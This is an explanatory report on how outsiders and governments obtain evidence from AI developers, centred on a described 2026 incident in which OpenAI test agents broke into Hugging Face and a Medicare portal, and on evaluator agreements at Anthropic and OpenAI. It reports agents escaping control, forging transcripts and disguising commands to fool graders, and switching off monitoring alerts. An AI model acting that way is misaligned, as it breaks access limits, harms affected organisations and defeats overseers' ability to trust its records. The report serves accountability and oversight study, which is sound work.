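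The agents had also falsified some of their own records. They expected a grader to read their transcripts and looked for ways to change them. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had disguised a command it ran. The examples found were small and obvious, but the team would have missed a good enough forgery. Here the software under examination had tampered with the files, rather than staff as at KPMG.

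The team could not read all the transcripts. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens (the fragments of words that a model processes). Even at one million tokens each, or roughly 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 30 years to read 1,300 of them. The team therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. For example, one agent's description of an attempt to slip malicious code into a private Hugging Face project did not make clear that it was malicious.

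GPT-5.6 Sol had run about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the team could not rule out that it had lied to them. Greenblatt later wrote that its output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones. A model from another developer would have avoided this conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read its transcripts. The team also could not question the model that had run the other 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

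OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the team paraphrased others in curly brackets. The public version opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. PwC and Protiviti gave no such assurance to readers of the redacted reports on Facebook.

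The team also admitted to a pressure unrelated to fees, which was that a developer who disliked the result might not invite investigators again. This had affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, the team wrote, though it stood by its conclusions. METR had more to lose than one investigation, since it has now agreed to do two further assessments at OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

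Even on these terms, the investigation improved the public account. The Decoder had summarised OpenAI's first disclosure as saying that the agents broke in to steal the solutions to a test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. They also found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

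The team thought the exercise set an excellent precedent. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. Both views are reasonable, because the team saw most of what the agents had done but had no mandate to ask whether OpenAI's managers should have stopped them.

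### OpenAI's account of its own conduct

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. It was 37 pages long, while the outsiders' report was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to help validate its main findings. METR's team had not seen OpenAI's report in advance and did not check its claims.

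The report covers what the outsiders could not investigate, including what OpenAI's staff knew before the attack. The table uses the dates OpenAI gives.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to agents in a test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
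| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that an intruder has administrator control of a shared software system, and OpenAI takes the system offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible and informs Hugging Face |
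| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI conceded that some of these early signs could have prompted an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The dates are more believable because they are embarrassing for OpenAI, but the explanations are harder to assess. OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the importance of the message board in early July. An outside investigator would want to ask the on-call staff why they let the test continue, whether anyone objected, and who approved the restart two days after the company found an intruder.

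Comparing the two reports also reveals a possible source of evidence. OpenAI told METR's team that replacing the software system on 6 July had erased all the messages on an earlier board, but wrote in its own report that it had preserved the old system's storage. Both statements can be true if the messages disappeared only from the system in use. In that case, someone with the power to demand the storage might still be able to read them.

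### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, only OpenAI knew that one of its agents had entered a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent entered the portal on 18 June (19 June in Australia) during a task to research medical spending, and it retrieved non-public as well as public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses government emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed.

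By 12 August OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach during a review of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the flaw in its portal on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public later that month.

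OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information, and offered to supply supporting evidence. Services Australia could test the flaw for itself, but OpenAI's transcript was probably the best record of what the agent had looked at.

On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a hearing of the Australian parliament's joint select committee on AI. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone, but had learned that partial information was better than none. Information Age reported that he also agreed the breach might not have been discovered without OpenAI's email. Even an inquiry with unlimited powers might therefore not have asked about it, because nobody outside the company would have known.

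Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had found no incidents on Australian websites beyond those already public. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said that his company had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none. Like Dye's investors, the committee could not check either statement. A firm may also honestly report nothing because it searched badly. OpenAI at least described its search, which was using about 7,000 processors to review some 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents. The review went back to November 2025, according to *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026).

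### What the committee could demand

Australian parliamentary committees can usually summon witnesses and order people to produce documents. Under the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987, either house can punish contempt with up to six months in prison, or fine a company up to A$25,000. The committee could have summoned a person in Australia or a local subsidiary, but had no practical way to make an executive travel from San Francisco or to collect transcripts from American servers. The Grenfell inquiry had the same trouble compelling Arconic's staff in France. Kwon testified voluntarily, and OpenAI chose to send him.

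OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. A separate Senate inquiry had also asked him and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in writing to attend a hearing in Canberra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Called To Appear At Australian AI Probe* (2026). Pearlman thought Kwon was senior enough to show that OpenAI was serious about repairing the relationship, but that Altman would have attracted more coverage. The committee probably lost more publicity than evidence through Altman's absence, because Kwon answered the question about the delay. But a chief executive who is asked who decided to wait four weeks cannot easily refer the question to someone above him.

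Parliament could get the government's internal messages but not OpenAI's. On 23 November the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, released almost 100 pages of emails and texts at the request of a senator, Fatima Payman. They show that the government caused part of the delay. Nearly eight weeks passed between the breach and 12 August, OpenAI took four more weeks to send its email, and officials took another nine days to pass the news to the top of the government. The messages also show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. This kind of evidence can embarrass governments too, so leaving its release to ministers is risky. Because the papers came from the government, they cannot show what OpenAI's staff said to one another between 12 August and 10 September.

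### Subpoenas in the United States

American authorities have a much better chance of compelling OpenAI to produce evidence, because the company and its records are within their reach. Several states began seeking information soon after the Hugging Face attack. Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition that demanded information from the company (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Alabama issued and published a subpoena, a legally binding demand.

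The 16 requests in Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) cover nearly everything METR's team had to leave out. The state wants all documents about the July attack, the safety measures around the test, and any other case in which an OpenAI agent entered a system without authorisation. It also wants the names of all employees who have raised concerns about the safety of model testing, along with the related documents. This may be the most useful request, given what insiders revealed at Peach Bottom and KPMG. It could also frighten staff who complained in confidence and did not expect a state government to learn their names.

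The instructions address many of the ways a firm can comply with a demand without giving useful information. OpenAI must explain its abbreviations, name whoever knows the answer if the company does not, and list every document it withholds as legally privileged. If a document no longer exists, OpenAI must say who destroyed it, when and why. Someone responsible for the response has to sign an affidavit.

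However, Alabama may regret asking for everything. At 500 words a page, 1,300 transcripts of 750,000 words each would fill almost two million pages. METR's team needed AI agents to read the transcripts and needed OpenAI's staff to explain how the collection was assembled. A state preparing to sue can expect much less help from those staff.

Three other American actions followed, with different powers and different rules about secrecy.

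| | Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Senate probe | California lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can compel | Documents, written answers and testimony. If a firm refuses, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the demand | Documents and testimony, if a committee issues a subpoena. A letter from one senator is only a request | Documents, written answers and sworn testimony relevant to the case, with a judge settling disputes |
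| What the public may see | Usually little until the FTC sues or settles | Whatever the committee decides to publish | The complaint, later filings and any trial, except for material the judge seals |
| Last reported stage | An official confirmed on 30 September that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers | Senator Josh Hawley opened it in September | The state filed it on 16 November, and no court had ruled on the claims when it was reported |

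The Senate could make the most information public, as it did in its 2013 report on JPMorgan. The FTC is more likely to obtain an enforceable order, like the one against Facebook, but its evidence may stay private for years.

### California's lawsuit and the 80 incidents

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sued the company in November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped.

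OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The state said this was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. It accused the company of otherwise providing little information, stonewalling the investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with the state and that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major developer had found.

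The figure of 80 came from OpenAI and does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out. It is also hard to compare with the 100 or more organisations that OpenAI had notified by early October, since one incident can affect several organisations and some incidents may affect none. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), so a count based on that monitoring could have missed some incidents. Still, the lawsuit revealed that OpenAI had counted more incidents than it had announced.

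The complaint also raises the question of which company first told the other about the attack, which METR's team had no mandate to answer. According to the state, OpenAI claims it realised that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. But OpenAI wrote in its technical report that it detected suspicious activity itself on 19 July, contacted Hugging Face about exposed passwords and other credentials, and then told Hugging Face that its own agents were probably responsible. Emails between the two companies should settle the question, and California can demand them in the lawsuit.

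The fines California is seeking are a weak threat. At $2,500 per violation from each of two named defendants, 80 violations would total $400,000, which is less than OpenAI says it spends in a day on reviewing its agents' past behaviour. A court might count violations differently, for instance by treating each misleading statement as one. California is also asking the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it works, which could cost far more.

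OpenAI can avoid a trial by settling. The state would then probably not publish most of what it had learned, unless it made publication a condition of the settlement.

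## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, two months before California sued OpenAI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside his company. He was also urging developers to improve their models more slowly. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, pledged the same day to match Anthropic's offer, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The evaluators would have an employee's access to internal systems and staff. They would resemble the examiners who work year-round inside the largest American banks, but no law required either company to let them in.

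The promises did not specify what the evaluators could read or publish. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations proposed terms for both in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories included scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which evaluate AI models. The evaluators would benefit from generous terms, but they also had the most experience working under restrictive ones.

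The signatories wanted evaluators to have the same systems, data, tools and offices as the senior employees who assess similar risks for the developer, and to be able to talk to staff candidly and in private. A developer should not own or govern its evaluators, do other significant business with them, or pay them anything that depends on their findings. The developer should admit several organisations with different expertise, let them report where they disagree, and not retaliate when they reach an unflattering conclusion.

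Under these conditions, evaluators would keep full editorial control and could speak directly to the developer's board. The developer could redact a report only through a time-limited process, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. A developer can describe almost anything about how it trains a model as intellectual property, so it matters who decides which interests are critical. The signatories did not name anyone to decide this. In a British statutory inquiry, the chair rules on such objections to disclosure.

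### METR's team at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, the nonprofit that had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic gave six METR staff company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis, but it can require METR to redact some sensitive information.

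A company that can only redact an evaluation must still let the verdict be published, even if it removes most of the reasons for it, whereas a company with a veto can block publication and the public may never learn that the evaluation took place.

Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. It therefore shows the information to evaluators, who publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. It wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does.

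Employee-like access helps when an auditor does not know what to ask for. Someone with a company login can search for a failure under any name the engineers might have given it, or notice employees discussing it, without knowing which database holds the record. Six people can still read only a small part of a large company's records, and cannot read about events that nobody recorded.

Access is also of little use to an evaluator who misunderstands the tests. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter, according to EconoTimes. If a second team can repeat a test and get the same result, the public has some reason to believe the result without seeing the underlying data. Anthropic was in early discussions with Hugging Face about Hugging Face becoming an evaluator.

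### Measuring how fast Anthropic improves its models

METR had already begun a separate investigation at Anthropic, under different terms, into how much AI was speeding up the company's own research and development. If each generation of models helps to build the next one faster, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them. Outsiders find the speedup hard to measure because companies use unreleased models internally.

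METR worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October and published the result on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

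Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, along with sample tasks and answers. It also supplied data on its training efficiency, computing power use, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. METR interviewed about 15 key staff and worked closely with two researchers whom it considered the company's best informed on this subject. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR calling this access "unprecedented".

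The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), by the consultant Markus Brinsa, METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and Anthropic did not offer them. Without access to the models, METR could examine how Anthropic had scored some answers but could not rerun the tests. The laboratory that examined Huawei's code had a similar problem in the years when it could not rebuild the products it was assessing.

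The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many standard tests into one number. METR compared AECI's growth since October 2025 with its earlier growth.

| Measure | Recent speed as a multiple of the earlier speed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, including new unreleased models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same question under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
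| The analysis with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's own figure, published with its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

A multiple of 1.9 means that Anthropic's models improved about as much in one year as they previously had in two. The multiple depends heavily on how fast the models improved in the earlier period. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, the multiple is 1.9. But if the old figures understated the earlier models, and the index really rose by 13.5 points a year, the multiple is only 1.4. METR offered this as one of two possible explanations for the lower figure in the table's third row. The other was that Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its rivals do.

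METR listed further reasons to doubt its estimate. The index measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on less clearly defined work. But the estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates have risen further recently and the index has sometimes understated practical gains. The team disagreed, but most of them settled on a figure of about two.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to train models, was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. On one reading, if Anthropic's speed has doubled, AI supplied 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and Anthropic would have reached 1.2 times its old speed without AI. If the speed is actually 1.3 times the old one, the same reading means AI supplied only 0.24 of the extra 0.3. METR also thought that causes other than AI had probably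 played a large part in late 2025.

Anthropic's staff reported much bigger gains. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and one person's productivity is not the company's. The answers could be accurate without contradicting METR's estimate. If coding takes half of a project's time and experiments take the other half, making only the coding 12 times faster makes the whole project about 1.8 times faster.

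METR's access clearly let it learn more than outsiders could have worked out. Mowshowitz points out that someone who knew only the public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. METR could include three newer models, known to it as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9.

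The investigation also shows how much an auditor with good access still depends on the firm. METR found no important bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed information, and METR was not confident in its final view. If METR had stopped in September, it might have published a different answer in good faith.

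Anthropic's interest in the result was mixed. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that a company is improving its products twice as fast. A finding of acceleration also supports Amodei's warning about the pace of AI, but embarrasses him because he is contributing to that pace. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a large acceleration. Their change of mind suggests that they saw persuasive evidence, but working closely with two well-informed insiders for 11 weeks may also have swayed them.

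### What Anthropic removed

For this investigation, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one EconoTimes describes for the embedded team. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether important findings depended on the redacted material. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic did not change the main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including a detailed description of the data METR had seen.

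METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. But because of the table, readers know roughly where the gaps are, unlike readers of PwC's redacted reports on Facebook.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who is responsible for its safety policy, defended the redactions on the day the report appeared. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post. He accepted that Anthropic had redacted a lot and this made METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that explaining what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision and said it was still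 weighing the arguments.

METR thought it a considerable drawback that the public cannot judge the hidden evidence or compare it with evidence from elsewhere, and so has to rely on METR's judgment far more than is ideal on such an important question. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be so, but METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The table's other analyses give results as low as 1.1, so a sceptical reader could accept all the published data and still doubt that much had changed.

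McCandlish's argument about a roadmap is better than most arguments for secrecy, because publication could cause the same harm that the investigation was meant to warn about. But the argument also applies to nearly everything an outsider would need to check the result, because evidence that research has become faster often also shows how it was sped up.

But this argument should weaken with time. If Anthropic now makes two years' progress in one year, its training methods from early 2025 will soon be of little use to competitors, so it could publish the evidence about them after a fixed delay. It could also show the full report to people who do not build AI models. Mowshowitz wants Congress to request the report, and to subpoena it if necessary.

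METR's work is not always redacted this heavily. Earlier in 2026, it examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR was able to state that, apart from exceptions it noted, the four companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The later investigation was about the speed of research, which is much closer to what these companies compete on. An evaluator that can show its evidence on one subject may therefore be able to show almost none on another.

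### Two versions of a risk report

METR's access also let it compare what Anthropic told the public with what Anthropic had written privately. On 14 August, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, covering the period up to 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It also disclosed that contractor chats had run without bioweapon filters for 11 months.

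The two versions gave different impressions of how much AI was speeding up research. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant effect, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, the central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

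The public sentence was not false, since it was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how unsure Anthropic was of it. An auditor who checked only whether each public statement was true would have approved the sentence. METR could see what was missing because it had both versions.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from this review too, so it could presumably have removed that judgment. Anthropic deserves some credit for leaving it in.

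The clarification still reached the public almost 12 weeks after the original report, by which time Anthropic had finished training two more models. METR also had no power to make the company act on its view, whereas a bank examiner who disagrees with a bank's managers can order them to fix the problem. Ajeya Cotra, who works for METR but wrote from her own reading of the November report, thought Anthropic had already crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised that Anthropic would report within weeks on its own position against that policy, and METR can publicly disagree with him.

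### OpenAI's four evaluators

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, the day California sued it. OpenAI offered the evaluators "some of the same internal resources" its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems, discussions with staff and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training).

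| | METR's study of research speed at Anthropic | METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | About 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks | Six people, announced in October 2026 | Six people for four months |
| Access | Data that Anthropic agreed to supply, and about 15 interviews | Internal tools and systems, almost as Anthropic's own risk team uses them | Selected models, records and monitoring systems, and researchers who can explain them |
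| Redactions | Any non-public information | Some sensitive information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. An employee can follow a suspicion into a part of the company nobody planned to examine, whereas OpenAI agreed in advance what each evaluator would study. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord it signed in September, and did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz thought the agreements might well satisfy the accord, but feared that OpenAI was retreating from Altman's stronger pledge. He also reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable and that others criticised the limits on access.

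OpenAI calls the agreements a "first phase", so it may intend to widen them. Giving evaluators a definite question can also help, because a team that may look at anything can spend months without establishing much. But OpenAI had already used a narrow scope in the summer, when its agreement with the investigators of the Hugging Face attack excluded OpenAI's safeguards. The new agreements cover some safeguards, which is an improvement.

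Apollo will investigate whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. It will assess four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subversion.
2. Demanding tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

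The claim about internal use depends on the claim about detection. If a model could plan sabotage without revealing it in its written reasoning, a search that found no sabotage would be weak evidence that none had occurred. Apollo will have access to the behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged, but OpenAI has reported that agents were able to switch monitoring off. Apollo will therefore also need to examine activity that was not flagged.

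METR will do some of this in a separate assessment of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it does well. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, and will choose its own priorities within the agreed limits. It can sample the records of the model's attempts, which is a better starting point than the set of transcripts OpenAI first gave investigators after the Hugging Face attack.

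Random sampling alone is not enough to detect rare misbehaviour reliably. If one attempt in 2,000 contains something serious, a run of ten million attempts would contain about 5,000 serious cases, yet a random sample of 3,000 attempts would miss all of them about 22% of the time. METR also plans targeted searches and experiments designed to provoke misbehaviour, and it will probably need them.

OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI later published data over time on its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text. Mowshowitz called this an excellent sign. Such data could help outsiders measure the pace of progress without depending on an evaluator having permission to publish.

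### What staff tell an evaluator

An unusual rule in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI bars Apollo from publishing information based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for two weeks in September. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitor's logs, it can publish the fact as its own finding. If there are no logs, it can ask OpenAI for a signed attestation, which would be better evidence than the engineer's memory and would make OpenAI responsible for its accuracy. But if OpenAI refuses, Apollo can publish only the refusal, and readers will not learn what the engineer said.

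The rule has a legitimate purpose, since engineers sometimes misremember or repeat rumours. It may also make them more willing to talk, because nothing they say can be published without confirmation from another source. But it gives OpenAI the most control over evidence that only a person can supply, such as whether someone raised an objection in a meeting. At Peach Bottom and at KPMG, the decisive information came from insiders.

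If OpenAI readily attests to routine facts, a reader can reasonably be suspicious when it declines. But if it often refuses on the general advice of its lawyers, a reader can learn almost nothing from a refusal. Apollo could help readers tell which is the case by publishing how many attestations it requested and how many it received.

Apollo plans two reports, one on the incentives in training and the other on its remaining questions. Both will include the questions it could not assess. Apollo can also explain how any redactions affect readers' ability to judge its conclusions. If the four months began with the announcement, Apollo will finish in mid-March 2027.

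### Evaluators with other business

Goodfire's role at OpenAI is less like an auditor's. It studies the internal workings of AI models, and OpenAI wants it to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it is awkward for Goodfire to evaluate a company that has considered buying it and could do so again.

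Anthropic's choice of Accenture raises a similar question. Accenture is a consulting firm that helps companies adopt AI. In December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic that included a dedicated business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude, Anthropic's model. A harsh evaluation of Anthropic could make Claude harder to sell to Accenture's clients.

Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could plausibly meet the financial requirement, because Anthropic can account for only a small part of its roughly $70 billion in annual revenue. But its partnership with Anthropic would be hard to reconcile with the AI Evaluator Forum's stricter condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the developer. The Forum's condition is safer,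 because the managers who run a partnership may care a great deal about it even when it is a small part of their firm's revenue.

METR has fewer ties of this kind. Donations fund it, and it accepts no payment from developers, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. But developers give it access and free use of their models, some of which it uses for its own research and engineering. A developer that disliked METR's conclusions could withdraw either.

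In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey, and METR criticised the survey's small sample and the way it framed the questions. In August Anthropic opened its internal data to METR, and in October it gave desks to METR's team.

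## Laws that let governments demand evidence from AI developers

METR and Apollo can examine Anthropic and OpenAI only while those companies agree to it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand evidence from the same companies and fine them for refusing. The EU's AI Act gives it these powers over providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission's AI Office supervises these providers. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that mostly require developers to report certain information without being asked.

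Earlier in 2026 the Commission could only ask developers for access to their models. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic was under pressure to give EU institutions access to its Mythos model. According to Agence Europe, Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament about Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, but offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access. A Commission spokesman said that once the AI Office had its new powers, it would make sure it got access to Mythos if necessary.

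### What the Commission can demand

The European Commission's basic tool is the information request. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets it request the documents that the Act already requires a provider to write, and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. The Commission does not have to suspect a breach first. Its request must state the purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. A provider may reply through its lawyers but remains responsible for what they write.

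The European Commission can also test a model, or appoint independent experts to do so. *Article 92* allows this when the Commission has too little information to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. A scientific panel can prompt such an investigation with a formal alert.

In July the Commission adopted detailed rules for these tests, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission can ask for source code, the model's weights (the numbers that encode what the model learned in training), access to the computers that run it, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. With such logs, a provider could see the testers' questions and train its model to answer them well, much as KPMG's staff improved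 the files they knew inspectors would read.

When the Commission chooses experts, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI provider, and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo and other evaluators with the most experience of these models have agreements with the developers, which could count against them but does not automatically exclude them. A provider may object to an expert but cannot choose one.

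Testing a model shows what it can do now, but little about what it did last summer or who knew about it. For that the Commission needs transcripts, logs and staff messages. It would mostly have to get these through information requests, which raises the usual problem of knowing what to ask for. Interviews would help, and Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission reserves the right to interview companies' staff during investigations. But Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the power to interview people and inspect premises as part of the rules for AI systems, meaning products built on a model. That power would cover ChatGPT more clearly than an unreleased model in an internal test.

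The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to ignoring a request, answering it misleadingly, refusing access to a model or breaking the Act's main rules for these providers. A company with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for withholding documents, while a witness in a British inquiry can be fined at most £1,000. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. Including negligence is useful because a company that searched its archive badly, as the Post Office did, may have been negligent even if it hid nothing.

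A fine takes time because the company gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings and can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice. In urgent cases, if there is initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage, the Commission may act before it opens proceedings, for instance by keeping a model off the European market.

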